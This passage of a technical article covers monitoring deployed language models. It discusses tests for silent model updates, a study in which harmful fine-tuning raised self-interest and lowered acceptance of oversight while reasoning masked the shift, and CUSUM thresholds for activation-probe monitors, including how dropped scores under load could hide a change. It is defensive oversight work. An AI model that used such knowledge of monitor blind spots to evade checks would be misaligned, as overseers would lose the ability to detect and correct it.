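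Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three models to remove their safety training and tested the resulting checkpoints. For Llama-3-8B, the test detected nearly 80% of changes with up to 2,000 prompts, even at the checkpoints closest to the original. It needed fewer prompts for larger changes. False alarms stayed below 5% when the researchers compared a model with itself. In another experiment, the test distinguished two models' translation abilities after about 100 prompts in nearly every run.

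The tolerance in Richter and colleagues' test is useful because almost every update changes something. But the test can overlook a change that appears on very few prompts, and it needs the old model or a supply of its answers. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* instead tests whether the model's parameters have changed at all, which suits an auditor checking that a provider still serves the same model.

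### Drift that reasoning hides

Jerry Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, from October 2026, uses a fixed set of questions to measure changes in traits such as self-interest and acceptance of human oversight. Each of these two traits has 30 questions, each with six wordings, and another language model classifies the answers. Every model answers twice, which shows how much the results vary when the model has not changed. Across 40 such comparisons on self-interest, the average difference was 0.6 percentage points, and a typical difference was about 3 points.

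Kaplan also calculated the smallest change that the questions would detect 80% of the time. For self-interest, it was about 3 points when Qwen3.5-9B reasoned before answering, and 6.5 to 11 points when it didn't or when the model was Llama-3.1-8B. Halving these figures would take four times as many questions.

Kaplan then fine-tuned Qwen on medical advice, some of which was subtly harmful. The table gives the change in the share of acceptable answers on self-interest, compared with fine-tuning on correct advice alone.

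| Harmful share of training data | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | −4.7 points |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

A developer who tested only with reasoning on would have seen almost no effect at 75%, but a measure of power-seeking taken from the model's activations had already shifted 71% as far as it did at 100%. This is good evidence for monitoring activations as well as answers, but the measure wasn't specific to harm. Fine-tuning on correct advice shifted it about twice as much as the harmful content did on top of that, without making the model more self-interested. To interpret such a shift, the developer needs a comparison model with the same amount of harmless fine-tuning.

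Two AI judges gave the questions about 6 out of 7 for looking like tests. Those that looked most artificial didn't drift any less, but this is little evidence of how a model that deliberately hides a change would behave. The study also covers only two small models. Readings from different servers running the same model differed by up to 3 points, so a service that used the questions regularly would need to allow for that variation.

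### Known updates and silent ones

A developer who knows when a model is updated doesn't need a change detector to find the update. If a release raises the probe's false-positive rate from 1% to 15%, a service with 1,000 benign requests an hour goes from 10 flags an hour to 150, and any reasonable rule raises an alarm within the hour. The alarm is correct, but the developer already knew that the model had changed. It is better to check the probe before the release, repair it if necessary, set a new threshold and restart the cumulative sum with a new baseline.

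The developer can estimate the new model's baseline in advance by running recent requests through it. The estimate is only approximate for long conversations, because the stored text contains the old model's replies and users may respond differently to the new model's. The developer should therefore check the baseline against the first days of live traffic.

Developers need sequential detection for silent updates, which may come from an outside provider, another team that changes the serving software, or a configuration error. The developer can run the fixed prompts every hour and apply CUSUM or an e-detector to the results, as with any other stream.

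The alarm should allow for harmless numerical differences. When Shire and Kim ran the same Mistral model on two types of GPU, the activations were identical at only one of 17 layers, but the false-positive rate changed by less than 0.3% of its value at every layer. An alarm triggered by any difference in activations would go off whenever the service moved to new hardware. An alarm triggered only when the fixed prompts' scores or false-positive rate moved past a set limit would not go off for that change, but would still catch an update that affects the monitor.

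## Setting thresholds for a service: a worked design

This section uses an invented service to show how to set thresholds from the earlier results. The service handles one million requests a day, and each of its 20 monitors tracks the hourly average of one probe's scores. The team that responds to alarms will accept at most one false alarm a quarter on average.

### From an alarm budget to a threshold

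A quarter has about 2,160 hours. Any of the 20 monitors can raise a false alarm, so each needs an average run length of 20 × 2,160 = 43,200 hours, or nearly five years. A CUSUM threshold of ln(43,200), or about 10.7, guarantees this.

Suppose a new kind of attack raises the scores of 0.5% of requests by two standard deviations. The average over all requests then rises by 0.005 × 2 = 0.01 standard deviations. The service receives about 41,700 requests an hour. If they are independent, the hourly average has a standard error of 1/√41,700 = 0.0049, so the shift is about 2.0 standard errors.

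Requests from the same user or agent tend to have similar scores. If requests come in clusters of m with a correlation of ρ within each cluster, the variance of the average score is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large as it would be for independent requests. For clusters of 20 correlated at 0.3, this factor is 6.7, and the same shift is 0.79 standard errors.

| | Independent requests | Clusters of 20, correlation 0.3 |
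|---|---|---|
| Shift in standard errors | 2.0 | 0.79 |
| Evidence per hour | 2.1 | 0.31 |
| Average delay | 5 hours | 34 hours |
| Requests served before the alarm | 210,000 | 1.4 million |
| Affected requests among them | 1,100 | 7,200 |

These delays are first-order approximations (the threshold divided by the evidence per hour) for a rule tuned to the true shift. Siegmund's formula, which Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay (2024), in *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart*, use to compare designs, is more accurate. For a rule that subtracts K from each standardised average and raises an alarm when the sum reaches H, the average time to an alarm is

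(e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²), with Δ = δ − K and b = H + 1.166.

Here δ is the true shift, measured in standard errors, and setting δ = 0 gives the time to a false alarm. In the clustered case, the formula also gives a delay of 34 hours at the threshold of 10.7, but the 20 monitors together would raise a false alarm only about once every two years. Lowering the threshold to 8.6 would use the whole quarterly false-alarm budget and cut the delay to about 27 hours.

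### Large clients and changing traffic

Real clusters may be larger than 20. *ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) analysed billions of requests to Alibaba's cloud service and traced most of the bursts and irregular shifts to a few top clients. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) studied 6.12 billion requests from 314,970 users of another platform. Most models there, including many popular ones, got more than half of their traffic from relatively few users.

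One large client can make a pooled average much noisier. If a single client sends 5% of the example service's requests, with the same correlation of 0.3 between them, and the rest still come in clusters of 20, the variance factor rises from 6.7 to 38 and the detection delay from 34 hours to eight days. The developer can avoid most of this increase by giving that client its own stream.

Changes in the mix of traffic also limit how small a shift the developer can detect. In one of Alibaba's workloads, the average prompt length varied by a factor of 1.63 within a day. Suppose that, after the developer adjusts for the hour of the week, ordinary changes in the mix still move the true hourly average by about 0.02 standard deviations. The delay with clusters of 20 is then about five days, and unlimited traffic would only cut it to three and a half. The developer should therefore estimate the standard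 error from the variation in past hourly averages, which reflects both clustering and changes in the mix, rather than from the number of requests.

### How long a window should be

A longer window gives a more precise average, but the developer has to wait for it to end. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) found that detectors that test each window separately generally catch more shifts with larger windows, although its measured delays exclude the time needed to fill a window. CUSUM relies less on long windows because it carries evidence forward from one window to the next. Reynolds and Stoumbos compared sampling schemes with the same number of measurements per unit of time and concluded that CUSUM works best with single measurements.

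In the clustered example, Siegmund's formula gives a delay of about 27 hours for both five-minute and hourly windows, and a rough calculation gives about 35 hours for daily windows. Window length matters much more for a serving fault that is obvious in a single window. The average delay would be half an hour with hourly windows and 12 hours with daily windows.

When windows are very short, conversations span several of them, so neighbouring averages are correlated. The shortcut of setting the threshold at the logarithm of the run length also puts it further above the level needed. With five-minute windows it gives 13.2, although 9.2 would be enough.

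An hour seems a reasonable compromise for this service, as long as the developer divides each average by the standard error for that hour. Otherwise, quiet nights will produce too many alarms. Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a guide to reliability alerts, gives the extreme example of a service that receives ten requests an hour, where one failed request is an error rate of 10%.

### Small and large shifts

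The developer doesn't know how large a future shift will be, so they might run several CUSUMs on each stream, each tuned to a different size. Three per stream makes 60 in all, which raises the threshold from 10.7 to 11.8. The table uses Siegmund's formula to compare one CUSUM tuned to a shift of 0.8 standard errors with three tuned to 0.4, 1 and 3.

| True shift in standard errors | One rule, delay in hours | Three rules, delay in hours |
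|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 210 | 140 |
| 0.8 | 33 | 38 |
| 2 | 9 | 8 |
| 6 | 3 | 1 |

The three rules take five hours longer than the single rule to detect the shift for which the single rule is best, but they detect a shift half that size nearly three days sooner, so they seem worth having. The developer may also want to detect falls in the scores, since a model update can lower them and so stop a probe from detecting what it should. That doubles the number of rules and adds about two hours to the delay for a shift of 0.8.

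### How many alarms are real

Suppose two real changes happen in a year and the monitors detect both. With four false alarms a year, Bayes' rule gives the share of alarms that are real:

2 / (2 + 4) = 1/3.

If the monitors miss one of the two changes, the share falls to 1/5. Harmless changes in the users would cause more alarms unless the baseline allows for them.

People often overestimate this share because they consider the detector's accuracy and forget how rare the event is. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, illustrates the mistake with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having the disease, because the healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick.

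Axelsson then considers a computer network with two break-ins a day. If the detector catches both but also raises 100 false alarms, only about 2% of its alarms are real. Axelsson expects that staff would learn to ignore such alarms, even if there were few enough to investigate. This is a judgement, not a measurement, but it is a good reason to consider the share of alarms that are real as well as the total number.

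The problem is far worse for single requests. Suppose 100 of the service's million daily requests are harmful. A probe that matched McKenzie and colleagues' best one, with 43% detection at a 1% false-positive rate, would flag 43 harmful requests and about 10,000 benign ones, so only 0.4% of its flags would be correct.

Raising the share of change alarms that are real adds little delay. If the team wants three in four to be real, it can allow only one false alarm every 18 months. This requires raising the threshold by ln(6), or 1.8, which adds about six hours to the 34-hour delay.

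### What each mistake costs

The right number of false alarms depends on what they cost. Let c_F be the cost of a false alarm, c_H the cost of each hour that a change goes undetected, r the number of real changes a year, D the evidence per hour, and γ the average number of hours between false alarms from all 20 monitors. The yearly cost is roughly

c_F × 8,760/γ + r × c_H × ln(20γ)/D,

which is smallest when

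γ = 8,760 × D × c_F / (r × c_H).

With two changes a year and D = 0.31, the best γ is about 1,360 times c_F/c_H. One false alarm a quarter is therefore best if each costs as much as 1.6 hours of undetected change. If each costs ten times that, the best rate is about one every two and a half years, which lengthens the detection delay by seven hours. A rough estimate of the costs is good enough, since even a tenfold error changes the delay by only that much. Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay's cost model also includes the time needed to find and remove the cause of the change, which a better threshold can't shorten.

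For single requests, Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds that minimise a weighted average of error rates. The weights are 50 for false positives on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false positives on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. Because the weights apply to rates and attacks are rare, a missed attack counts for more than a false flag on ordinary traffic, even though its weight is a tenth as large. With 100 attacks in a million requests, one percentage point is 10,000 false flags or a single missed attack, so one missed attack adds as much to the average as 1,000 false flags on ordinary traffic.

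### A low threshold for review, a high one for action

The team can use the threshold of 10.7 to start a review and a higher one to trigger an intervention, such as rolling back an update or switching off a feature. A threshold of 14.4 limits the 20 monitors together to one false intervention in ten years. In the clustered example, the sum reaches 14.4 after about 46 hours, which gives reviewers about 12 hours to look at the evidence before the intervention. With two real changes a year, about 95% of interventions would be justified.

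That figure depends heavily on the baseline and the standard errors being right, and no developer has enough past traffic to check a rate of one in ten years. It would be sensible to have a person confirm any intervention that affects many users.

Google also matches the response to the urgency of the problem. Its guide starts from an error budget, the number of failures a service may have in 30 days. It suggests calling an engineer immediately if the service uses 2% of the budget in one hour or 5% in six hours, and opening a ticket for the next working day if it uses 10% in three days.

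The cascade that Kramár and colleagues built for single requests sends the language model only the requests that score between two thresholds, about 8% of them in one configuration. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes a similar compromise for network security, where acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. Its waiting-time policies are used to decide when to respond.

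### After an alarm

The quarterly budget assumes that each monitor restarts from zero after a false alarm.

Restarting the monitor immediately, before anyone knows whether the alarm was real, also helps test whether it was. If nothing has changed, the same monitor has only about a 0.1% chance of raising another alarm within 48 hours. If the change in the clustered example is still present, a second alarm will come after about 34 hours on average. A wrong baseline would also cause repeated alarms, so the team should check the baseline and the scores on fixed prompts before concluding that users have changed.

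If nobody restarts the sum, it keeps rising while the change lasts and can stay above the threshold for days after the change ends. Google's guide warns that such lingering alerts cause confusion and recommends alerting only when a much shorter recent window also exceeds the limit. It also recommends suppressing duplicates, which matters here because one change may set off several of the 20 monitors.

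Once the team accepts a change as the new normal, it restarts the sum with a new baseline.

### Replaying past traffic

The developer can test the whole design on stored traffic before relying on it. For this service, a replay would have four steps:

1. Run all 20 monitors over past traffic and count the alarms.
2. Pick a random starting hour and raise the scores of 0.5% of requests by two standard deviations from then on. Choose whole clients or conversations, because a real change would probably affect related requests together.
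3. Run the monitors again and record the delay. Count a detection only if the alarm doesn't also occur in the original traffic.
4. Repeat with other starting hours and other sizes of shift.

Khilar used this kind of paired comparison to test detectors of coordinated accounts, inserting artificial campaigns into weeks of real chat traffic. In the weeks used for tuning, one detector caught 36% to 42% of the campaigns disguised with ordinary prompts, but it caught none in the 17 later weeks. The developer should therefore keep some past traffic out of the design process.

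The inserted shifts also have to be realistic. Khilar's artificial accounts made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in each window, a far larger share than an attacker would have on a large service. A replay should include harmless events too. When Khilar simulated customers running a mathematics benchmark from several accounts, one detector raised an alarm in about 80% of weeks.

A year of traffic is too short to confirm the false-alarm rate. If the true rate were eight a year, twice the budget, the developer would still see four or fewer about 10% of the time. Testing lower thresholds gives the developer more alarms to count. In the clustered example, a threshold of 5 should produce about 150 alarms a year, and raising the threshold by one should make alarms about 2.7 times rarer. If the number of alarms falls more slowly than that, the hourly averages are probably correlated, and the threshold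 of 10.7 is too low. Real changes in the past traffic will also distort the count, so someone has to look at what happened around the largest alarms.

### Records dropped under load

The design so far assumes that every request gets a score, but a busy service may not be able to score them all. Undercurrent, the software that Khatri described in November 2026, can run probes separately from text generation and keep activations in a short queue until the probe is ready. The developer can set a full queue to drop the oldest activation, drop the newest, or make the model wait.

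Khatri tested these options with a deliberately slow probe, which took about twice as long to process an activation as the model took to generate a token. Of 1,008 activations, the probe processed 479 when the queue dropped the oldest and 503 when it dropped the newest. Making the model wait avoided any loss, but it cut generation speed by 53%. With faster probes, the queue never held more than one activation. The test ran GPT-2, a small model, on a laptop processor, so it doesn't show how often a large service would lose data.

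Leaving requests unscored at random adds little delay when requests are clustered. If half of the invented service's requests went unscored at random, the delay would double from 5 to 10 hours with independent requests. With clusters of 20, it would rise only from 34 to 38 hours, because requests in the same cluster provide largely the same evidence.

However, losses under load happen in busy moments rather than at random. *FineServe* (2026) found that the busiest 5% of seconds contain nearly 9.5% of requests even for the least bursty group of models. Suppose clients that send requests in bursts account for 10% of traffic and score half a standard deviation above everyone else. If the service loses half of their scores, the hourly average falls by 0.024 standard deviations. This is more than twice the rise the monitors are supposed to detect, so the losses could hide a real change.

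Losing part of a response also changes its score. Dropping the oldest activations gives more weight to the end of the response, and dropping the newest gives more weight to the beginning. If the developer uses the highest token score, missing tokens can lower the response's score but never raise it, so the service may seem safer when it is busy.

A better approach is to randomly choose which requests to score before they start, at a rate the probe can handle at peak times. Undercurrent counts every dropped activation, so the developer can track losses separately and exclude the hours when they were high. Probes that can block a request also need a rule for timeouts. Undercurrent can either let the request continue or stop it. In both cases, the developer should record the score as missing, because counting it as low or high would move the hourly average.
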